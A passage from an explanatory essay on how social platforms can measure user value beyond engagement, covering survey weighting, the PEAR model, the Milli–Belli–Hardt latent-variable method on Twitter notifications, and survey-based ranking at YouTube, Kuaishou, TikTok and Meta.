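Weighting also works only if, within each group, people who answer are like people who don't. If light users are twice as likely to answer about an item they value, they actually value only 25% of items, and the average weighted by users falls to 34%. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that response rates rose with satisfaction. They trained a model to predict whether someone would respond, based on the user, the item and the context, and used the predictions to weight the answers. In a live test, unsatisfying engagement fell most among the people least likely to answer surveys and rose slightly among those most likely to answer. *USM* (Yu, Wen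 and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar correction at TikTok. Neither method can measure the views of people who have already left.

Random assignment does not remove this bias from A/B tests, because a change to the product can affect who responds. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) simulated a change that did not affect satisfaction but raised the response rate from 9% to 15%. Because the probability of answering was related to satisfaction, the change seemed to raise satisfaction by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

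### What the answers mean

People may also describe themselves too favourably. Jacobs and Wallach cite research finding that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles would not correct the average, because most of the errors are in the same direction. Flattering answers to a feed survey would cause the same problem, and some groups of users may give them more often than others.

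Survey answers also depend on the question, so a company's choice of question largely determines which sense of value it measures. Yu and colleagues describe one TikTok survey that asks whether the user liked a video and another that asks whether the video is suitable for the platform. Ana could dislike the water report and still consider it suitable. She could also say it was worth her time, which Facebook has asked about in its own surveys.

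### When a value metric has to raise engagement

Yu and colleagues support their satisfaction measure by saying that it correlates strongly with daily active users. A company might go further and accept a measure of value only if ranking on it raises engagement. That test of validity is circular, because another measure is needed for the cases where engagement sometimes misrepresents value, and the test rejects the new measure in just those cases.

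Suppose a company tries ten changes that its new measure favours, and all ten make users better off, but only six raise daily use and the other four lower it. If the company keeps only those six, its records will seem to show that whatever helps users also raises daily use. Jacobs and Wallach quote a more general version of this problem, which is that people distrust a new measure if it disagrees with the established one and don't need it if it agrees exactly. For this reason, Milli, Belli and Hardt did not evaluate their measure by engagement.

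A measure's agreement with retention is still some evidence that it captures value, since people tend to return to things they value. A company may also have good reason to reject a change that would drive away many users, but that is a business decision and has little bearing on whether the measure is valid. In the Facebook and YouTube cases, better content eventually came with increased use, so the companies did not have to choose between them. A change that helped users but permanently reduced use would be less likely to stay in place long enough to be published as an example.

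### Optimising what can be measured

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, ask whether a platform could increase value without measuring it. In each round of their model, the platform shows a user two items and she picks one or neither. Popular items have the same base value V for everyone. Niche items have a base value of −1 for most people but (1 − p)/p for a small share p of users, so their average is zero. Picking neither also has a base value of zero. A random amount is then added to each option, and she takes the best. If the two items have base values a and b, then

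probability that she picks an item = (eᵃ + eᵇ)/(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

expected value of her choice = ln(1 + eᵃ + eᵇ)

The platform observes only her choices, and its engagement is the number of rounds in which she picks something. With V = 1 and p = 0.01, one user in a hundred is a niche fan, for whom niche items have a base value of 99:

| Items shown | User | Probability of a pick | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
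| Two popular | Anyone | 84% | 1.9 |
| One of each | Not a fan | 76% | 1.4 |
| One of each | Niche fan | Almost 100% | 99 |

A fan gets much more value from seeing a niche item, but her probability of picking something can rise only from 84% to 100%. Showing one item of each type for a single round lowers engagement by about 10% and raises value by about 28%, averaged over all users. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement shows only popular items and so never identifies the fans.

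Their remedy, called PEAR, starts every user with one item of each type. After each choice, it updates the probability that the user is a fan, and it switches to showing only popular items if this probability drops below its starting value. In the example, fans almost always pick the niche item and other users do so only 9% of the time, so one round is usually enough to tell them apart.

How much engagement PEAR loses depends on how much weight the platform gives to later rounds. When fans are extremely rare and only the current round matters, PEAR produces 10.6% less engagement than the popular-only policy and 29.3% more value. If each round instead counts for 99% as much as the one before, the loss of engagement shrinks to 0.12% and the gain in value grows to 53.4%. By the model's formulas, however, if more than about one user in 160 were a fan, PEAR would also produce more engagement at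 this weighting, and a company that valued later rounds this highly would have a commercial reason to look for fans.

PEAR requires the platform to know the values in advance. Besbes and colleagues also simulate a simpler policy that doesn't need this knowledge, using users with a wider range of tastes. The policy shows one item of each type for a fixed number of rounds, then shows only the type the user picked more often. When strong tastes for niche items were rare and the platform was patient, this policy also gave up very little engagement for a large gain in value.

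This would be harder on a real platform. The model has one niche, and a platform with a thousand niches would need at least a thousand rounds to try them all on each user. Users in the model never tire of a type, change their tastes or leave for good. Nearly all of the gain goes to the niche's fans, while everyone else loses a little in the early rounds, so calling this an overall improvement assumes that value can be added up across people.

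The model's most important assumption is that users always pick what is worth most to them. The model therefore leaves out impulse and regret, and engagement in it misleads the platform only because it doesn't measure how much someone likes what she picks. PEAR doesn't need a measure of value because it treats picking a niche item as a sign of great enjoyment. On a real feed, a user may pick a niche post because she loves it or because she wants to argue with it.

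## Inferring value from behaviour: the method of Milli, Belli and Hardt

What a user does next can help tell these two cases apart. If she opens a post and then taps "see less often", she probably did not value it. Few people tap that button, but a large platform has enough who do to show which other behaviours tend to go with complaints. Milli, Belli and Hardt built a statistical method on this idea and fitted it to data on notifications that Twitter sent to millions of users. At the time, Milli was an intern at Twitter, Belli worked there, and Hardt was a paid consultant to the company.

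The method would replace the weights that engineers set by hand. Engineers would choose one behaviour whose relation to value they are willing to assume, and draw a diagram of how the behaviours depend on each other. With a few further assumptions, the platform's data then determine how much weight each of the other behaviours gets.

### Value as a hidden variable

In the model, every item shown to a user has a value V, which is 1 if the user values the item and 0 if not. Nobody observes V, which makes it a latent variable. The platform observes only whether the user clicked, replied, shared and so on, and the model treats each of these as a yes or no too. The aim is to calculate

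P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that the user values the item, given everything she did with it. A company could calculate this for past items and train its ranking system to predict it for new ones, in place of a weighted sum of likes and replies. Behaviour would then count only as far as it is evidence of value.

The behaviours also depend on each other, since a user has to open a tweet before she can reply to it. The model represents this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on. Once we know the values of a behaviour's parents, the variables that come before them don't help us predict it any further.

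The anchor variable, A, links the hidden variable V to value. Without it, V could stand for boredom or an interest in football and the network would fit the data equally well. Milli, Belli and Hardt chose "See less often", which Twitter users could tap on a notification, and assumed that nobody taps it on something they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. A platform could also use a positive anchor, such as an upvote, and assume that this probability is close to 1.

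### What complaints reveal about favourites

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how one anchor can give meaning to other behaviours. Suppose that users value half of all notifications and complain about 2% of them. All of the complaints concern the half that users don't value, so the complaint rate in that half is

P(A = 1 | V = 0) = 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04

Suppose also that behaviours are independent of each other once we know V. Someone who doesn't value a notification is then equally likely to complain whether or not she marked the tweet as a favourite, which was Twitter's name for a like. Users favourite 5% of the tweets, and in 0.02% of cases they both favourite and complain. These cases must be 4% of all the favourites on tweets that users don't value, so

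P(favourite, V = 0) = 0.0002 / 0.04 = 0.005

P(V = 1 | favourite) = 1 − 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.9

The method treats the tweets people complained about as a small random sample of all the tweets they didn't value. People seldom favourited the tweets in this sample, so a favourite is good evidence that someone valued a tweet.

The same calculation fails for clicks. Suppose users click on 30% of notifications, and both click and complain in 1.4% of cases. Then

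P(click, V = 0) = 0.014 / 0.04 = 0.35

P(V = 1 | click) = 1 − 0.35 / 0.30 ≈ −0.17

A probability can't be negative, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. About 4.7% of clicks led to a complaint, but under the model, no behaviour can have a complaint rate above 4%. People often click to find out what a notification is about and complain once they know. Clicking therefore makes a complaint more likely even among people who don't value the tweet, so the network needs an arrow from clicking to complaining.

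Changing the share of valued notifications could hide this problem. If users valued 60% of them, the complaint rate among the rest would be 5%, and the estimate for a click would be 0.07. That is a valid probability, but it would make a click strong evidence that the user did not value the tweet.

### Adding the path from clicking to complaining

With the new arrow, the model needs two complaint rates for notifications that users don't value, one for those they clicked and one for the rest. Calculating these rates requires knowing how often users click on notifications they don't value. Milli, Belli and Hardt estimated this by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with notifications that its algorithm had chosen. Platforms often have both kinds of data, because many A/B tests compare an algorithm with a random baseline.

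They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the algorithmic ones. They also assumed that people respond to a notification they value in the same way in both sets, and likewise for one they don't. Suppose, to continue the example, that users clicked on 20% of the random notifications and 30% of the algorithmic ones. Then

0.20 = P(click | V = 0)

0.30 = 0.5 × P(click | V = 0) + 0.5 × P(click | V = 1)

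and users must click on 40% of the notifications they value. Of the 30% that they click, 20 percentage points are valued and 10 are not, so P(V = 1 | click) is 0.67.

The complaint rates follow. Users click and complain in 1.4% of cases, all of them among the 10% that they clicked but didn't value, so the rate after a click is 14%. Without a click it is 0.6% out of 40%, or 1.5%. If people favourite a tweet only after clicking, the calculation for favourites now uses 14%:

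P(V = 1 | favourite) = 1 − (0.0002 / 0.14) / 0.05 ≈ 0.97

The estimate for favourites rises from 0.90 to 0.97, and the estimate for clicks rises from an impossible value to a reasonable one. But the estimate for clicks no longer depends on complaints, only on the two click rates and on what the designers assumed about the value of the two sets of notifications.

### The identification result

Milli, Belli and Hardt prove that calculations like these have a unique answer under three assumptions. The proof starts with any combination b of behaviours other than the complaint. The platform knows how often b occurs with and without a complaint, and it wants to know how often b occurs with and without value. If it also knows the complaint rates for valued and unvalued items, it has two equations with two unknowns:

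P(b, A = 0) = P(A = 0 | b, V = 0) × P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 0 | b, V = 1) × P(b, V = 1)

P(b, A = 1) = P(A = 1 | b, V = 0) × P(b, V = 0) + P(A = 1 | b, V = 1) × P(b, V = 1)

In matrix form this is z = Mμ, where z holds the two known frequencies on the left, μ holds the two unknown frequencies P(b, V = 0) and P(b, V = 1), and M is the two-by-two table of complaint rates. The solution is μ = M⁻¹z. For favourites in the first example, the equations are

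0.0498 = 0.96 × μ₀ + 1 × μ₁

0.0002 = 0.04 × μ₀ + 0 × μ₁

which give μ₀ = 0.005 and μ₁ = 0.045. Dividing μ₁ by the total of 0.05 gives 0.9 again.

The first assumption, value-sensitivity, makes this inversion possible. Whatever else the user did, the probability of a complaint must differ between items she values and items she doesn't. The determinant of M is the difference between those two probabilities, so if they were equal, M would have no inverse and complaints would carry no information about value. The assumption is doubtful for people who never looked at Twitter's notifications tab, because the "See less often" button appeared only there and they couldn't complain without it.

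The second assumption is that the anchor has no children, meaning no other behaviour depends directly on it. This is reasonable if a complaint is usually the last thing a user does with an item. The designer then needs complaint rates only for each combination of the complaint's parents, not for every combination of behaviours.

The third assumption is one-sided conditional independence. Among people who complain, the probability of value must not depend on the complaint's other parents, meaning the other variables that directly affect whether someone complains. A complaint must therefore be equally strong evidence about value whether the person opened the tweet or only saw the notification. Milli, Belli and Hardt justify this by arguing that people complain only when they are sure of their opinion. On Twitter the assumption added nothing, because if nobody ever complains about something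 they value, the probability of value among complainers is zero whether or not they clicked. It would matter for an anchor that is sometimes wrong.

Under these assumptions, four inputs are enough:

1. How often each combination of behaviours occurs, which the platform counts in its logs.
2. The overall share of items that users value, which Milli, Belli and Hardt set at 0.5. They argue that this choice matters little because it mostly rescales the results.
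3. The probability that a user values an item she complains about, which they set at zero.
4. How often the complaint's other parents, such as clicking, occur for valued and for unvalued items. This comes from the comparison of random and algorithmic notifications.

The last step of the proof is like filling in a two-by-two table that sorts clicked notifications by whether users valued them and whether they complained about them. The inputs give the row and column totals, and the third assumption gives the number that users both valued and complained about, which is zero here. The other cells follow by subtraction. In the example, users clicked but didn't value 10% of notifications. They complained about 1.4%, so they didn't complain about the other 8.6%.

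The theorem guarantees only that the inputs determine a single answer. An impossible result such as −0.17 shows that an input or assumption is wrong, but wrong assumptions can also produce believable numbers.

### Three networks for Twitter's notifications

Twitter notified users in the study when, for example, several people had liked a tweet or someone had tweeted after a long silence. A user could open a notification from her phone's home screen or click on it in the notifications tab. She could then reply, retweet, quote the tweet, mark it as a favourite, follow a link or watch a video. Twitter also recorded whether she lingered on the tweet for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds, and whether she then spent a long time in the app. She could turn such notifications off for her home screen at any time, and the model attributed her doing so to any she had seen within the previous day.

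Milli, Belli and Hardt fitted three networks to three days of data. In the first, all behaviours are independent once we know V, as in the first example. The second adds the steps that the app requires, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. The third, the full network, also has arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". The table, based on the paper's appendix, shows the estimated probability of value for a notification that drew each behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt replace negative numbers with zero in their main results.

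| Behaviour | Independent behaviours | Required steps only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicking in the tab | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opening from the home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Long time in the app afterwards | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watching a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingering over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
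| Clicking a link | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingering over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
| Favouriting | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeting | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingering over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoting | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The negative numbers in the first column have the same cause as in the example. By the formula for independent behaviours, −1.194 means that complaints were roughly 4.4 times as common among people who clicked as among people on average. The second network gives few impossible probabilities, but most behaviours still lower the probability of value below the assumed average of 0.5. In the full network, every behaviour except turning notifications off raises it.

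The full network also distinguishes combinations of behaviours. A long time in the app gives a probability of 0.906 if the user opened the notification from her home screen, but only 0.641 if she clicked it in the tab. Someone who clicks in the tab is already using Twitter, so less of her long visit can be attributed to the notification. A weighted sum with one weight for long visits would add the same amount in both cases.

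Milli, Belli and Hardt present this as an advantage over weights set by hand. Another advantage is that a platform can refit the model when users' habits change. For example, when Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one presumably became weaker evidence of interest. Refitting the model on new data could account for this without anyone choosing a new weight.

The perfect score for quoting seems to be weak evidence that people value the tweets they quote. The formulas give exactly 1 if nobody in the three days of data both quoted a tweet and complained about it, and people often quote a tweet to mock it.

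### Not complaining as evidence of value

In the full network, lingering for more than 12 seconds scores slightly above replying, and lingering for more than 20 seconds scores above retweeting. Passive viewing time is the kind of signal that critics of engagement trust least. Milli, Belli and Hardt describe several other comparisons in the table as reasonable, such as favourites scoring above link clicks, but don't discuss these two.

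The result may be sound, since people who read a tweet for twenty seconds have often found it interesting, and those who reply are sometimes angry. But a long tweet also takes longer to read than a short one, whatever the reader thinks of it, and someone who dislikes a tweet enough to complain may do so after five seconds and move on. Long reading times and complaints would then seldom occur together, even if many of the people who kept reading gained nothing from the tweet.

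The underlying difficulty is that the method treats an absence of complaints as evidence of value. It doesn't require everyone who dislikes a tweet to complain, but once it has taken clicking and opening into account, it does require the complaint rate among them to be the same whatever else they do. People absorbed in an argument may break this rule. Suppose, in the example with the 14% complaint rate, that users reply to 2% of notifications and that half of these replies come from people who would rather not have seen the tweet. If only 1% of those people complain, replies and complaints occur together in 0.01% of cases, and the model gives

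P(V = 1 | reply) = 1 − (0.0001 / 0.14) / 0.02 ≈ 0.96

when the true figure is 0.5. Unlike the result for clicks, this error looks entirely plausible. Had Ana received the video mocking nurses as a notification, her long viewing and her furious reply would both have counted in its favour unless she also thought of tapping "See less often".

Deliberate feedback may not fully separate temptation from value either. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) model both a user's choices and her ratings as mixtures of an item's enrichment, or inherent value to her, and its temptation. They assume only that enrichment has more weight in her ratings than in her choices. Suppose a gossip clip has an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 10, while a documentary has 6 and 2. The user rates the documentary higher only if enrichment has more than two thirds of the weight in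 her ratings. If it has 60%, the clip scores 5.2 and the documentary 4.4. She might never complain about the clip, even if she would have been better off without it.

### What the designer decides

Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge that the designer's choice of anchor and network determines what "value" means, and one purpose of their method is to make designers face this choice. With "See less often" as the anchor, a valued item is roughly one that the user wouldn't ask to see less of, so value is close to a stated preference. With a button for reporting abuse as the anchor, value would be closer to inoffensiveness.

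The designer also has to interpret the anchor correctly. A user might like a tweet but tap "See less often" because her phone buzzes too much. If one complaint in ten in the first example concerned a valued tweet, the estimate for favourites would rise from 0.9 to 1. A larger share would push it above 1, which is impossible. The paper recommends research into users' reasons but doesn't report any such research for this button.

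Complaints are also scarce. *Beyond Positive Signals* (2026), a paper on learning from negative reactions, notes that this is true of explicit negative feedback in general. The matrix inversion magnifies any errors in counting complaints. In the first example, 10,000 notifications would include 500 favourites, only two of them with a complaint. A third complaint would lower the estimate for favourites from 0.90 to 0.85. With a million notifications, the uncertainty falls below 0.01. Twitter had enough data for common behaviours, but a small platform might not, and neither might a large one that wanted a separate model for each language.

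The people who complain may also be as unusual as those who answer surveys, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

Some random notifications must have reached people who liked them, so the assumption that they have no value is false. If users valued a fifth of them, the estimate for clicks in the example would rise from 0.67 to 0.78, and for favourites from 0.97 to 0.98. The estimates that depend most directly on the comparison therefore change most.

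A more important concern is that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. Milli, Belli and Hardt warn of this and call their comparison a heuristic for rough estimates. By the paper's equations, the score of 0.652 for clicking means that users clicked on random notifications about 70% as often as on algorithmic ones. If Twitter's algorithm had just become good at writing tempting notifications, the extra clicks would still have counted as evidence that clicks show value. The method was meant to separate value from engagement, but here it relies on a system that may have been optimised for engagement.

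### How well the results support the method

Milli, Belli and Hardt examined only one of the five kinds of validity evidence, internal structure. They expected every behaviour except turning notifications off to raise the probability of value, and some behaviours to raise it more than others. The full network met these expectations, but they had added its last arrows after the second network failed to meet them. In the data, people were also more likely to complain after clicking or opening, which was a separate reason to add the arrows. But because the network was revised until its results met expectations, it still needs to be tested on something that did not guide the revision.

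The expectations may also be wrong. The paper notes at the start that people may reply in anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation. If some behaviour really were a bad sign on average, a network that correctly showed this would have failed the test.

The paper doesn't compare the estimates with survey answers about the same notifications, or report an experiment in which Twitter ranked notifications by estimated value and measured whether users were better off. It describes assessing validity as an ongoing process that one study can't complete, which is fair for a paper that proposes a method. The Twitter results show that the method can run on a large platform's data and produce an order of behaviours that its designers find sensible. But a measure that might replace engagement also has to track value better than engagement does, and the results don't show that this one does.

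It is feasible to compare the model's estimates with survey answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that viewers' answers to a short questionnaire shown under videos correlated strongly with their later behaviour, although very few viewers answered. Even a few thousand answers about notifications could have shown whether people valued the tweets they lingered on as often as the model estimated.

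### Later uses and rivals

Milli later used a simplified version of the method to choose ordinary weights. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, studied data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook, with the "love" reaction as a positive anchor. They took the value of every other reaction to be its correlation with "love". They then allowed for the fact that a platform can predict some reactions more accurately than others, and proved that in their model the best weight for users is proportional to

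value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

where value-faithfulness measures how much more likely the behaviour is on an item of higher value. If one behaviour has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4, and another has 0.4 and 1, the second should get twice the weight of the first, because the system can predict it much more reliably.

Weights chosen this way produced more value than weights based on faithfulness alone, or than Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The top links also contained less misinformation and came from higher-quality websites. The gain in value depends on the anchor, since the study used correlations with "love" to define the value it then measured. The improvements in accuracy and quality are better evidence because the study measured them using fact-checks and independent ratings of websites. But "love", like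 any measure based on likes, would not capture the value of the report of lead in Ana's water.

The same paper explains why hand-set weights like X's remain common. Engineers can understand a weighted sum and adjust it to shape the platform. Milli, Pierson and Garg also note that automated models of latent value usually can't account for creators who change their posts to get a higher score.

The Twitter model is also limited by having only two levels of value, so it treats a tweet that bored someone the same as one that annoyed her. Annoyed people probably complain more than bored people, so the model would overrate behaviours common among bored people and underrate those common among annoyed people. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, use three levels: satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied. They report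 that an earlier two-level version of their method sometimes maximised obviously negative feedback, because strong approval and strong disapproval are both rare and the method could not distinguish them.

Their method starts from the idea that someone who ignores everything responds the same way whatever she sees. The system therefore estimates which item it showed from the user's response alone. Suppose it had ten items to show, each with a probability of 10%. If the response more than doubles the probability of the item it actually showed, to over 20%, the method classifies the user as not indifferent. A "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike or Twitter's "See less often", then helps to separate dissatisfied users from satisfied ones.

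This approach can learn that people express themselves differently, while the Twitter model describes all users with the same probabilities. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, some users gave every word the opposite of its usual meaning, and the system correctly separated both the users and the words into two groups. But Maghakian and colleagues have to assume that each user shows satisfaction in the same way for all content. This assumption fails for someone who "likes" jokes but reads serious news without "liking" it, however much she values it. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions in which the reward comes only at the end.

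The most extensive recent use of the general idea is at YouTube. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, don't cite the Twitter paper, but they also treat behaviour on YouTube Shorts, the site's feed of short videos, as imperfect evidence of a hidden value. Their model has three hidden quantities instead of one: how much a person consumes, how actively she responds, and whether her response is positive or negative. Satisfaction surveys and negative feedback determine which direction of the third quantity counts as positive, so they partly serve as an anchor.

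The model first predicts each behaviour from the length of the video, the user's general habits and the current session, without considering whether the video suits the user. The hidden quantities then explain the difference between this prediction and what the user did. A like therefore reveals less when it comes from someone who likes nearly everything than from someone who seldom likes anything, and a long video does not score higher just because it takes longer to watch. The Twitter model counted seconds without this correction.

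Chang and colleagues compared videos that people had liked with videos they had disliked or rejected. The two groups were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart on the third quantity, the direction of the response, but about the same on consumption. It was therefore hard to tell from how much someone watched whether their reaction was good or bad. This gives some support to critics of using lingering as a signal, although most viewers press neither button and may behave differently. YouTube's score still includes consumption as well as the direction of the response, but it leaves out how actively people respond, because an active response can be hostile.

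In a 14-day A/B test, the new model raised YouTube's main measure of "viewer enjoyment" by 2.67% without significant harm to the other measures the company tracked. The Twitter study had no comparable test. But the YouTube paper doesn't explain how the company measures enjoyment, and it says its hidden value does not mean long-term value to the user. If the enjoyment measure draws on the same likes, dislikes and surveys as the model, part of the gain may only show that the model predicts them well.

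## Survey answers and return visits as ranking targets

YouTube's model of hidden value uses survey answers mainly to tell good reactions from bad ones. A platform can also rank posts by the answers themselves. It can't ask about every post, so it asks about a few and trains a model to predict what people would say about the rest.

### From a few answers to a score for every post

In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, engineers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou describe asking users "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of these requests get an answer, so the company gets at most one answer for every 10,000 views, or about one every fifty days from someone who watches 200 videos a day. Kuaishou asks only after a person has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it gets no answers about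 videos that people swipe away at once.

The platform can then weight the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't, and train a model on them. The inputs usually include predictions the platform already makes, such as the probability of a like, along with facts about the user and the post. The output is the probability of a favourable answer. The platform can calculate this for any post and add it to the ranking score:

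score = Σ (weight of behaviour × predicted probability of behaviour) + w × predicted probability of a favourable answer

In the first example of a ranking formula, post A scored 0.20 and post B scored 0.33. Suppose the survey model predicts a 60% chance that the user will call A worth her time and a 30% chance for B. If the formula adds these probabilities to the scores with weight w, the posts tie when w is about 0.43. At w = 0.5, A ranks first by 0.50 to 0.48. The survey doesn't determine w, so somebody still has to decide how many likes a favourable answer is worth.

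Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that one platform's models for predicting survey answers typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the post with the highest predicted answer out of a hundred would get, on average, an answer half a standard deviation above the mean. Perfect predictions would raise that to two and a half. Even the smaller gain could matter on a feed that chooses posts hundreds of times a day. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, since people don't always rate the same video the same way.

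Survey answers are also difficult to train on, because clicks and views vastly outnumber them and so have much more influence on the network. Kuaishou therefore keeps a small separate set of parameters that only survey answers can change. It also trains the main ranking model to put videos that people called satisfying above those they called unsatisfying. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of its service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% in one and 0.5% in the other, while "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Time in the app rose by 0.4% and 0.3%, and a measure of seven-day retention rose by 0.04% in both.

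Surveys can also serve as a safeguard. After TikTok launched the model by Yu and colleagues, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and people surveyed called videos inappropriate 2.06% less often.

### What platforms had learned by 2024

Cunningham and colleagues based their review on a daylong workshop, published studies and leaked company documents. The workshop's eighteen participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual posts. Much of the evidence comes from companies describing their own unpublished experiments, so outsiders can't check it.

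YouTube's surveys are among the better documented. The company asks viewers what they thought of a video and uses a neural network to predict the answers of people it didn't ask. A 2019 paper cited by Cunningham and colleagues describes this model and how YouTube uses its predictions in ranking. One version of the survey offered the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable because, as several workshop participants noted, people seldom choose anything but a 4 or a 5 on an ordinary five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, and a question that gets a favourable answer for almost every video is of little help in ranking them. YouTube also asks about a whole visit, for example whether the home page showed too many clickbait videos or too few new topics.

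Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers. Participants had often found that people answered very differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. A company can therefore choose a question whose answers support what it already wants to do. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. In that case, the agreement between the survey and those measures is weak evidence that either is valid.

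In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they later say they don't like them. An internal Facebook analysis from 2020 found that posts with very high reach, especially the top one or two percent, were less often "good for the world" and more often "bad for the world" than average. This resembles the example of six posts in which engagement was informative overall but misleading at the top. Zuckerberg's observation is more relevant to user value than the 2020 analysis, because a post can be bad for the world and still please the person who sees it.

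Adding predicted survey answers to the ranking has helped with specific problems. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly on predicted "worth your time" answers, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. When it later used taps on the small cross in the corner of a post to predict dislike, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of what Facebook called viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. On most platforms only a few percent of people ever use controls other than following, but their choices can improve everyone's ranking.

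The evidence on retention is weaker for ranking on surveys than for ranking on engagement. When platforms kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, those users used the platforms much less. In Twitter's long-running experiment, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but not every survey did, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this. A correlation also doesn't show that ranking on the survey would bring more people back.

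Satisfaction with a whole platform is much harder to change than reactions to single posts. When Facebook reorganised its feed around friends' interactions in 2018, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Most experiments with ranking change such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. This could mean ranking matters little to how people feel, or that most changes to ranking are too small or too brief to show up in survey answers.

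Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the metrics in a ranking formula from those used to decide whether a feature launches and those used as goals for a team or the whole company. The distinction matters for surveys because a company can add predicted satisfaction to its formula and still judge every launch by daily active users. Engineers will then tend to choose the weight on satisfaction that brings in the most users, which could be close to zero.

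### What Meta's 48.3% measures

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey on Facebook's short-video feed that asks people in randomly chosen sessions how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers, converts them to yes or no, and uses them to train a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as input.

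Social Media Today reported that before the surveys, Meta's recommendations achieved only "48.3% alignment with true user interests", and that this had risen to more than 70%. Both numbers appear to come from Meta's post, but they measure different things. Meta compared two ways of predicting the survey answers, an older rule of thumb and the new survey model:

| Measure | Meaning | Old rule | Survey model |
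|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that people rated as matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of people's actual matches that were predicted | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |

Precision rose from 48.3% with the old rule to 63.2% with the new model. The only figure above 70% is the new model's accuracy, which is not comparable with the old rule's precision. None of these numbers is the share of videos in the feed that match people's interests.

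We can still estimate that share. If all three measures come from the same answers, both columns of the table imply that people rated about 39% of the surveyed videos as matches. Out of 1,000 videos, about 393 would be matches. The old rule would pick out 369 videos and be right about 178 of them, while the survey model would pick out 411 and be right about 260. Always predicting "no match" would be right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model, at 71.5%, improves on that, but by less than the headline suggests.

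Meta uses the new predictions at the retrieval stage to help select which videos will be ranked. In the final ranking, it modestly boosts videos that probably match a user's interests and demotes those that probably don't. In an A/B test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% is a relative change and a high rating means roughly the same as a match, the share of matching videos would have risen from about 39% to 41%.

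### Asking people whether they will come back

Questions about interests or satisfaction concern the video someone has just seen. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, instead asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for "more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, on a large social platform that they don't name. Under the same conditions, they asked a second sample to what extent the video matched their interests (58,872 answers) and a third whether it was worth their time (76,263).

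The survey appeared over the feed immediately after a video, with a thumbnail that people could replay. It covered skipped videos, which Kuaishou's rule would often exclude, as well as watched ones. Before launching it, the researchers interviewed eight Americans about how they understood the question, and seven could reliably tell it apart from the other two questions.

People's answers to the different survey questions partly overlapped. Within a type of content, a user's average answer about returning correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with interest. The answer about returning was closer to "worth your time" for learning and do-it-yourself videos, and closer to interest for celebrities and fashion. The answers had little statistical connection to any single kind of engagement.

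Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict who would come back the next day. Someone counted as returning if they watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The basic model used 28 days of past behaviour, activity on the same day, the person's reactions to the video, and facts about the video and the user. The researchers added the answer to one survey question at a time and compared accuracy:

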